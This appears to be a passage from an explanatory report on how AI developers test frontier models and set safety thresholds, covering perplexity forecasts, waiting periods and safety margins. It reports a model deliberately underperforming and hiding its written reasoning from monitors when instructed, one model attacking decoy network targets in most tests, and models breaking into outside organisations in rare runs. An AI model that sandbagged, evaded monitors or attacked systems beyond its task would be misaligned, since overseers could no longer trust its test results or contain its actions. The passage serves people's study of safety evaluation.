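A model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes experiments in which Astra, when instructed to evade its monitors, could underperform on purpose without being detected. It was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors read. OpenAI saw this behaviour mostly when it asked for it, and found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. But a future model that hid its abilities without being told to might be just as hard to catch.

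If a model writes a working attack during testing, that proves it can write one. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have tried hard enough or the model may have performed below its ability.

The same caution applies to tests of behaviour. OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated network with decoy targets, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, unless Astra behaved well because it recognised the decoys.

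A model can pass tests by luck, even if it isn't deceiving its testers. If it has no failures in n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 tests without a failure, it could still fail up to about 1% of the time. Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations in about one of every 23,500 runs with internet access. To rule out a rate that high, a developer would need about 70,000 runs under realistic conditions without a break-in.

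### Forecasts, earlier tests and safety margins

A developer can forecast a test result and act before it comes in. OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards during development when the company expects a model to reach the Critical capability level, even if it hasn't yet. But it is hard to find a measure that the developer can predict and that is also evidence of danger.

OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. It is the inverse of the probability that the model gives, on average, to the piece that actually comes next:

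perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of pieces in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to piece i. If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and if it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each of a series of agreed thresholds. The proposal follows an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

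Developers can often estimate a model's perplexity before a large training run begins, because it usually falls smoothly as they train with more computation. But perplexity measures general ability and can't show whether a model is better at medicine or at hacking. It also misses improvements that come from letting a model reason for longer, and its values are hard to compare between companies, as Pachocki acknowledges, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because those come from its internal code. A government could use perplexity to decide when to look closely at a planned model, but not whether the model is dangerous.

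OpenAI suggests that the test for passing the first threshold should be how well people can monitor the model. The company reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If that trend continued, a strict rule could stop one of OpenAI's own next models.

Developers can also test more often. OpenAI's framework lets the company assess a version of a model saved during training as if it were finished. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has also required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside customers. These reviews address METR's complaint about late testing.

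Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable, but staff can use it for safety work once they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days when a model is much more capable than its predecessor. A waiting period applies even if nobody has yet recognised a dangerous ability, but it helps only if people study the model carefully during it.

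The remaining remedy is to stop well short of the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80 on some test, and its score rises by five points with each week of training. Staff test it every two weeks and take another week to act on a result, so the model could gain 15 points between one test and the action that follows the next. The test may also underestimate the model's ability by up to 10 points. The developer should therefore stop when the measured score reaches 55.

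Because of its margin, the developer in the example would stop some models that would never have reached 80, and it would lose ground to competitors with a smaller margin. Testing more often would let it use a smaller margin. But no reasonable margin is enough if an ability appears all at once, or if the model hides it during testing.

OpenAI used a kind of margin on 7 August, when it restricted Astra because it could not prove that the model was below Critical. Waiting for proof that Astra had reached Critical would have left it under weaker controls for another 25 days. But the weights existed before the restriction, and anyone who had already stolen them would have had a model with Critical abilities. To guard against that, OpenAI would have had to forecast the danger and tighten its security before it trained Astra.
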